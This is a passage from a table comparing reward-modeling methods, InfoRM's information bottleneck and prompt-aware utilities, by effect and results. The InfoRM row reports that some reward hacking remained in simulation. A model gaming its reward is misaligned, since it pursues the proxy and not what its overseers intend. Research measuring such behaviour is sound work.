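| InfoRM | Adds an information bottleneck | Compression removed spurious features and weakened safety features | Gold reward kept rising in simulation, but some reward hacking remained |
| Prompt-aware utilities | Changes the loss for each kind of prompt | Reward distributions changed; no evidence on hidden states | None |
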